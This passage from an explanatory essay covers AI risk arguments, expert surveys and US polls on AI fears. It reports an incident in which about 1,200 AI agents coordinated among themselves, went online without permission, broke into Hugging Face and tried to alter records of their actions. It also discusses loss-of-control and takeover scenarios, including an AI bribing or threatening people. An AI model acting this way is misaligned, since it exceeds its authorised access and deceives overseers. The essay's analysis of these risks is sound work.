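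An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 has made those doubts harder to sustain. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents hacking exercises to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Although their assignment was limited, they gained access and help that nobody had authorized. However, the test rewarded hacking, and nothing in the account suggests that the agents had a lasting aim of their own.

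A system that sought power would do little damage if people could stop it, so the argument also assumes that they would fail to. The obvious reply is that weaker systems will misbehave first and give plenty of warning, as those 1,200 agents did. Outside investigators later studied the agents' reasoning, and developers can use what they learn. Such warnings are probably the best reason for optimism if progress is gradual. They would help less in an intelligence explosion, because several generations of AI might pass before anyone had fixed the faults of the first. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice problems, and that a misaligned system might pass its goals on to the successors it helps to build.

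Finally, the loss of control has to be both disastrous and permanent. An escaped AI system would still need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people provide for now. It would have good reason to keep them alive, and they could cut off its power if they acted together. That protection would last only until robots could maintain the machines. Even before then, the system could bribe or threaten the people it needed, as human rulers do.

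Small disagreements about each premise lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of disaster by this route at 59%, while someone who gives each 60% should put it at 8%.

### What researchers say about extinction

The 2023 survey had several questions about the worst outcomes. In the one about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median probability of 5% and an average of 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%.

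Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or period they specified.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
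| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Respondents gave a higher probability to a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI than to a disaster caused by AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. Naming a particular cause perhaps makes a disaster easier to imagine. Different people answered each question, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, but the answers are clearly not precise measurements.

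Concern about extremely bad outcomes extends to highly cited researchers and to optimists. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Nearly half of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones did the same. But 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A respondent could hold both views by thinking that the public worries about the wrong things.

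### Why a small chance can be enough

Many people who worry about extinction think it unlikely, but they think we should judge a danger by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 5% chance that all of them die amounts to an expected 400 million deaths. Cutting the chance from 5% to 4% would save an expected 80 million lives. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, as people do from ordinary disasters. Some philosophers also count the loss of all future generations, though the argument holds without it.

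This reasoning can fail even though the arithmetic is correct. The 5% figure is a guess, and for some respondents it may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If the real chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, which would still matter but would make AI a much smaller concern than malaria. The reasoning also becomes absurd when the probability is tiny and the stakes are unlimited, because it would then oblige us to give our savings to any stranger who threatened to destroy the universe. A chance of 5 or 10% is far too high for that objection to apply, if the figure is roughly right.

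In practice, the argument from a small chance of catastrophe more often fails because people count the danger on one side only. Suppose that delaying AGI by a year would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save an expected 8 million lives. But about 60 million people die every year, and if AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million people would die because of the delay. These totals are so close that a slightly different guess about either effect would reverse the answer. A delay might also give the lead to a less careful developer and leave the danger as great as before. A small chance of catastrophe is therefore a strong reason to look for ways to make AI safer that have few downsides, and a weaker reason to adopt any particular measure that has large ones.

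### Obedient machines and dangerous people

Making AI obey its users would solve only part of the problem, because some users want to do harm. A model that could find weaknesses in computer systems or plan laboratory work would be dangerous even if it fell short of AGI. Researchers took misuse more seriously than most other worries. In the 2023 survey, 73% said that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

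By 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so a criminal could presumably direct similar agents at a bank. Chan and colleagues also cite incidents that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported from their own tests. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and since attack and defence happen largely on computers, both could speed up together. A small hospital that takes months to install an update would still be at a disadvantage, because the delay comes from its staff and procedures rather than a lack of clever software.

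Defence is harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into each recipient. Faster design therefore helps an attacker more than a defender.

The main reason to doubt that AI will lead to biological attacks is that attackers need more than knowledge. Materials, equipment and practical skill would still limit most groups today. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money, sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, because the cult had used a harmless strain. But a knowledgeable adviser would have pointed out that mistake, and AI could give many more people such an adviser.

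Many economists expect bottlenecks to slow AI's economic effects. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that these bottlenecks also make the economy easier to damage, because an attacker needs to break only one of them, such as the financial system. Misuse could therefore do great harm years before AI makes people much richer.

Companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by watching for suspicious users. These safeguards do little once anyone can download and modify a model of similar ability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that such open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. They mention this as a possible advantage, since a technology that spreads quickly is harder for one government or company to monopolise. But the short lag also means that a company's safeguards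 can keep a new ability from criminals for only about four months.

### Why developers might race anyway

Some AI developers say the technology is dangerous, yet they don't slow down. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers an explanation. In the following invented example, two companies each choose to take time over safety or to race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to company A, and the second is its value to company B.

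| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if they both slow down, because they get safer AI and neither falls behind. The worst result for either company is to slow down alone. If A were sure that B would slow down, A would do the same and get 4 instead of 3. If A expected B to race, it would race too and get 2 instead of 0. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that B will. Two companies that both want to be careful may therefore race because neither trusts the other enough.

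Trust would not help if winning alone were worth more. If the 3 were a 5, each company would do better by racing whatever the other did, although both would still prefer a world where both had slowed down. An intelligence explosion could raise the payoff for winning alone in this way. In the faster case in the earlier table, a company with a three-month lead starts with software about one and a half times as good as its rival's. After 17 months its software is 14 times as good, though its lead is still three months. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the advantage of automating research first also gives companies an incentive to take people out of the process, which is how the race makes a loss of control more likely.

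A government can change the payoffs for companies under its own laws. A penalty worth 3 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both versions of the game. No authority can impose such a penalty on the United States and China. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack it first. They recommend that countries share information about incidents and develop ways to check that others are keeping agreements. Inspections raise each side's confidence that the other has slowed down, which is enough in the first version of the game. In the second, countries would also have to agree on a penalty and be willing to impose it.

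The developers may also have less in common than the table suggests. In the table, everyone would prefer to slow down together, but AI researchers did not agree on that in 2023. AI Impacts asked 675 of them what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change would affect all projects equally. Although this assumption removed the fear of falling behind, 38% chose faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. Better inspections would not persuade a developer who wants to go faster even when everyone else has agreed to wait.

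## What the public fears most, according to polls

When asked about AI in general, far more Americans are worried than enthusiastic. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The figures a year earlier were 50%, 10% and 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Someone who is "more concerned" may be thinking of a fake video, a lost job or human extinction, and pollsters have to ask more specific questions to find out which.

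### The polls of autumn 2026

Several people in the AI industry had publicly warned about the dangers of AI before the Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed American adults in September 2026. Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all.

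Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More people chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). People who feared both had to pick one, so the share who fear AI agents at all must be larger than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

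Distrust of the industry was about as common as fear for human survival. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Most respondents (86%) supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

Most people wanted AI development to slow down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought development was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

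Many of the same people expect AI to do some good. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, and 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed it would make life worse. 69.5% also expected harmful unintended outcomes, which is compatible with expecting AI to improve life overall.

### Which fear comes first

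The polling company YouGov (2026) asked about one of the longest lists of fears in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. Each respondent rated ten of fifteen possible results of AI, chosen at random. Everyone also answered a separate question about the end of the human race.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
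| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Manipulation of behaviour | 53% | 80% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 75% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 50% | 78% |
| More dependence on technology | 49% | 77% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 47% | 78% |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 46% | 74% |
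| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 72% |
| Help for criminals | 39% | 69% |
| Stronger social biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race (separate question) | 18% | 45% |

Most neighbouring rows are effectively tied, so the exact order means little. About 730 people rated each of the fifteen results, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points either way. The order also depends on how we count. If we include people who are somewhat concerned as well as those who are very concerned, job losses rise from eleventh to eighth and propaganda drops from third to joint tenth. Deepfakes are at or near the top on both counts, and extinction is last by a wide margin.

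Most of the top fears, such as deepfakes, propaganda and the loss of privacy, are already familiar and don't depend on AGI. Few respondents expected AI to surpass professionals across the board within ten years. Only 14% thought it would be better than people at running a business by then, and 37% thought so about creating software. The main exception among the top fears is the loss of human oversight, which is close to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it may also reflect distrust of present-day AI. In the same survey, 53% trusted American military leaders more than military AI to make decisions about deadly force, and 3% trusted the AI more.

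The wording of a fear can greatly change where it ranks. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, reports a study of sixteen concerns in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Yet "the facilitation of criminal activities", which would include scams, ranked second from last among YouGov's fifteen results. Scams are probably easier to picture, especially for someone whose grandmother has received a phone call that used a cloned voice.

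People also rank their concerns differently when asked what the government should do. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half considered technological innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competition with China. Jobs were in the lower half of YouGov's list by strong concern, but here they were level with human control. Perhaps people expect more from a government on unemployment than on deepfakes, or jobs may have ranked higher because the list was shorter.

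Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that job losses, including his own, were his main concern about AI. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. A poll that allowed only one answer would have recorded only his concern about jobs.

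### How many people fear extinction

The share of Americans who appear to fear that AI could end humanity ranges from about one in six to three in four, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The lowest figure comes from YouGov (2025), which asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction.

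| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Put AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |

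Part of the spread may come from the dates, because Quinnipiac's poll followed the September warnings. But the wording alone could account for much of it. "Could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause the end", so more people can agree with it. People can also be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might be very concerned and still answer "unlikely" to The Argument's question.

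News reports often leave out these distinctions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a September poll saw a moderate risk. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that most Americans expect disaster, which none of these polls found.

The question about causes measures how AI compares with other dangers. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI, at 16%, was about level with volcanoes and tsunamis. Respondents could choose only three causes, so a popular answer left less room for others. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans, which may be why fewer Democrats (12%) than Republicans (18%) chose AI. An earlier YouGov poll, from April 2023, let people rate each danger separately, and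 at least four other possible causes of extinction still worried more people than AI did.

### Who became more worried

Single polls are a poor guide to whether fear is growing, because a change of wording can affect the results more than three years of news. According to Our World in Data, comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and YouGov's repeated surveys are among the few sources. YouGov has asked the same question about AI and "the end of the human race on Earth" since 2023. In the table below, the 2023 figures come from YouGov (2023) for April and YouGov (2023) for November, and the 2024 figure comes from a summary by the marketing publisher MarketingProfs.

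| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Worry about extinction was therefore no higher in the spring of 2026 than three years earlier. It had fallen in between, and YouGov (2025) found it rising again after March 2025, so the last two rows alone show a sharp increase.

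The stable total can hide changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned that month, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Other polls also suggest that the parties have only recently divided over AI. In Pew's June 2025 figures, reposted by prorevnews (2026), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their share had fallen nine points since 2023 while the Democrats' share had risen. The Clearer Thinking study, whose data Travis M. dates to October 2025, found no statistically significant link between politics and overall concern.

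A year later, Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September 2026, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

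Some of the gap between the parties existed before the September warnings. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have widened the gap, since voters often take their views on unfamiliar issues from party leaders. But even in the autumn, majorities of both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

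### Fear for society and fear for oneself

Many people expect AI to harm society but have little effect on their own lives. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 46% thought its effects on society would be negative, and 28% thought so about their own lives. People who were more pessimistic about society than about themselves mostly expected AI to leave them neither better nor worse off, or weren't sure. Greater optimism about their own lives doesn't explain the gap, because the same share (31%) expected positive effects on society and on their own lives. While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, only 19% thought it would affect their own lives that much.

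Other surveys also found more concern about society than about individuals. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 48.6% considered AI very risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it very risky for the average American. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% were highly concerned about society, while people were about evenly split on their own situation. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

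Jobs are the clearest example, because pollsters ask about jobs nationwide, in people's own industries and about their own work. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Among people with jobs, 41% expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release with the same title as the September one, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

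These answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, total employment would fall, and nine workers in ten would be right to expect to keep their jobs. Some people who expect fewer jobs are also retired and have none to lose. Still, workers may be underestimating their own risk, as smokers and drivers often do. By the spring of 2026, 74% of respondents in YouGov's survey knew nobody who had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 2% said it had happened to them.

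Engagious (2026), a communications firm, found a similar pattern when it tested arguments about AI on focus groups in August. The claim that AI makes people dumber didn't persuade participants, because those who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. But they worried a great deal about children. Focus groups can't measure how common a view is, but YouGov's March survey on technology found 79% concerned about its effects on children's development.

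Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers told Gallup they were worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% in 2025. The question, printed in full in Gallup (2023), was about things happening "to you, personally, in the near future". It referred to technology in general, so the results also include workers who fear losing their jobs to warehouse robots. The next table compares Gallup's results with those of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked about AI specifically.

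| Workers worried that their own job will become obsolete | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because of technology (Gallup) | 13% | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Because of AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | not asked | 24% | 21% | 30% |

Gallup's samples of workers are small (491 people in 2023), so a change of several points could be due to chance. Both pollsters found a slight fall in 2025 and a clear rise in 2026, which is more convincing. Both also finished their 2026 interviews before the September warnings. Quinnipiac published its figure in March, and Gallup surveyed 1,200 adults between 3 and 24 August, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026).

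Even so, more workers worried about reduced benefits than about technology making their jobs obsolete. According to Sputnik's summary, 33% worried about reduced benefits, 24% about being laid off and 21% about a cut in pay or hours. Technology ranked second, up from third in Gallup's 2023 poll, where it came behind cuts in benefits and wages.

Fear varies with age, though not in the same way in every poll. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 feared becoming obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over, who have fewer working years left in which AI could replace them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about the number of jobs. But two months later, CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults and found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs. It suggested that their greater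 familiarity with AI might reassure them.

Evidence from workplaces counts against that suggestion. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* draws on four waves of Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or year to fear that their job would disappear within five years. Using AI may have shown them how much of their job it can do. But heavy users also tend to work in jobs that AI can do more of, so they might be more worried even if they had never tried it. Among employees whose managers followed well-structured practices, those who used AI more were not more anxious.

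### Experts and the public

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions about the next twenty years in the United States.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
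| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts were also much more likely than the public to think that AI would help people make difficult decisions (58.3% against 36.9%). The fact that some experts work in the industry can't fully explain their optimism, because superforecasters, whose forecasting skill gives them no stake in AI companies, were the most optimistic of the three groups about AI's overall effect. Experts' optimism is also selective, since they are no more hopeful than the public about relationships.

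An earlier Pew study, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found a wider gap. In 2024, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years. The experts' figure nearly matches the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but the public's is 25 points lower. The Institute's public respondents may have been more optimistic because people who answer a long series of forecasting questions are more interested in technology than their neighbours. That is more likely than the public's mood improving so much by 2026, given Pew's other results. Pew's respondents could also say that the effects would be equally good and bad, and about a third did.

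Experts and the public agree more closely about which dangers deserve attention. False information, such as deepfakes, was also the top concern among AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, where 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The public's most common fear is therefore hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding of the technology.

### Outside the United States

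Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, with Australia, Brazil and Greece close behind, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

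South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, so living with automation does not by itself make people fear AI. International comparisons are otherwise hard to interpret, because "concerned" may be a stronger word in one language than in another. Trends within a country avoid that problem, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the September warnings, suggests that worry was growing in Britain too.

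### Worry that doesn't decide votes

In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. So only about 2% of voters did both, and most who ranked AI as a top issue had some other reason for doing so.

That survey came before the September warnings, but AI did not reach the top of voters' concerns after them either. On 29 October, shortly before the midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led the list. Voters who fear losing their jobs to AI may well have counted that fear under the economy, so such lists can understate how much AI matters to them.

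The low priority people give AI also raises doubts about the extinction figures. If people believed that they and their children would probably die because of AI, most would presumably rank it above health care. Some may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Others may believe it but expect it to happen long after the next election, or see no way to prevent it by voting. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so most had little reason to choose a party based on the issue.

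Jain expects public opinion to shift quickly once the danger is no longer theoretical, as he argues it did with abortion. Polls had long found that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. There is a hint of a similar shift on AI in the same survey, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two already most exposed to AI.

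For now, many worried people seem resigned. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, fears for his job and has thought about killer robots, but he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

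## Whether forecasts and insiders' warnings make people worry

People who expect AI to take over most work are often worried about it, but polls cannot show that the expectation causes the worry. It may be the other way round, if people who already distrust technology companies find alarming forecasts easier to believe. Researchers can test this by showing a forecast to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who have not seen it. In most experiments since 2024, a warning raised concern a little. In the one that varied the predicted date, a nearer date added almost no concern.

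### A forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 two political scientists, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated how much they worried about losing work, and said which government policies they supported.

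Forecasts with earlier dates, such as 2026, generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article in *The Journal of Politics*, given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Earlier dates also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

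News accounts of the study disagree about which forecast dates caused more worry. UC Merced's own article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 forecast caused a statistically significant increase in worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* says that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

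ScienceBlog's version does not follow from the university's. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 5 points and the 2026 text by 3, and chance alone could easily produce a rise of 4. Only the 2060 text's effect would be statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between the texts could still be due to chance. The claim that distant dates worry people more is not in the abstract, so the safest reading is that the date made little difference.

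Menon and Zhang suspected that people found the 2060 forecast more believable. A nurse who read in March 2024 that AI might replace her within two years, for example, could see no sign of it on her ward. According to the university's article, the forecasts also did little to change people's views on when job losses would come. This weakens the study as a test of whether expectation causes concern, because the forecasts people read may have hardly changed what they believed. If the 2026 group never came to expect AI in 2026, its answers are weak evidence about people who do.

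The combined result may be due to the list of jobs rather than the date attached to it. People may worry more after reading which jobs machines might take, perhaps including their own, even if the list has no date.

### Political speeches about jobs

A larger experiment did change what people wanted from politicians. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, except for a control group, which read none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and wrote down their reasons.

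| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

Sample size may explain part of the contrast with Menon and Zhang. Their groups had about 610 people each, too few to reliably detect a shift of less than about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Battiston and colleagues had about 2,700 people reading each statement and 3,304 in the control group, enough to detect a shift half that size.

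The statements also contained more than forecasts. The pessimistic one promised policies to protect workers, so readers may have been agreeing with that promise. The pattern was much less clear when people chose among specific policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. A tax on robots was an exception, because readers of the pessimistic statement supported it clearly more than readers of the optimistic one did. Menon and Zhang asked about specific policies, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

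Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Nearly 43% said they would, but only about 3% did so when they got the link. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered the share who said they would sign by about 3 percentage points. A politician who talks about AI may therefore change people's opinions without gaining active supporters.

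Most participants had heard this kind of warning before. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce jobs, although only 24% knew that language models work by prediction. An experiment like this measures the effect of one more warning on people who have been reading about AI since ChatGPT appeared. Even if that effect is small, the earlier coverage may have had a large one.

### Headlines about extinction

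Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings about human extinction on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The participants were American, apart from 1,500 in Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

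The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was real but modest, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, it was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for critics' claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the third they rated it 0.11 points higher, and both differences could be due to chance. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, so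 they were right to apply a stricter one.

The finding covers only what individuals think. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and parliaments. A respondent can give every danger a high rating, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time.

Extinction warnings also seem ineffective at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see nothing in extinction scenarios that relates to their own lives.

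### An evening at Harvard

A full argument might worry people more than a few headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

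Kestin and Soares could match the answers to both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. These 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them did not change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
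|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers most and also became more confident in them. The fall among experts comes from only two people. The study had no control group of people who took the survey without hearing the talk, and some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker, who was also one of the study's authors.

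The audience was already very worried when it arrived. The median AI researcher in 2023 answered 5% to a similar question, though that question didn't assume that nobody would restrain the companies. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters asked about the same statement in a national poll in July 2023.

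Before the talk, people who already knew the argument well did not give higher estimates than newcomers, which makes a lasting effect less certain. If hearing the argument raised estimates permanently, theirs should have been higher. Perhaps the effect fades within weeks, or perhaps only newcomers who were already frightened chose to spend an evening on such a book.

### How the warnings left the field

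For years, people who feared advanced AI mostly talked to one another, company leaders and officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Their warnings reached the wider public in 2023 through two open statements.

In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It dealt with work as well as survival, asking whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI,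 Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Kestin and Soares later used the sentence in their survey.

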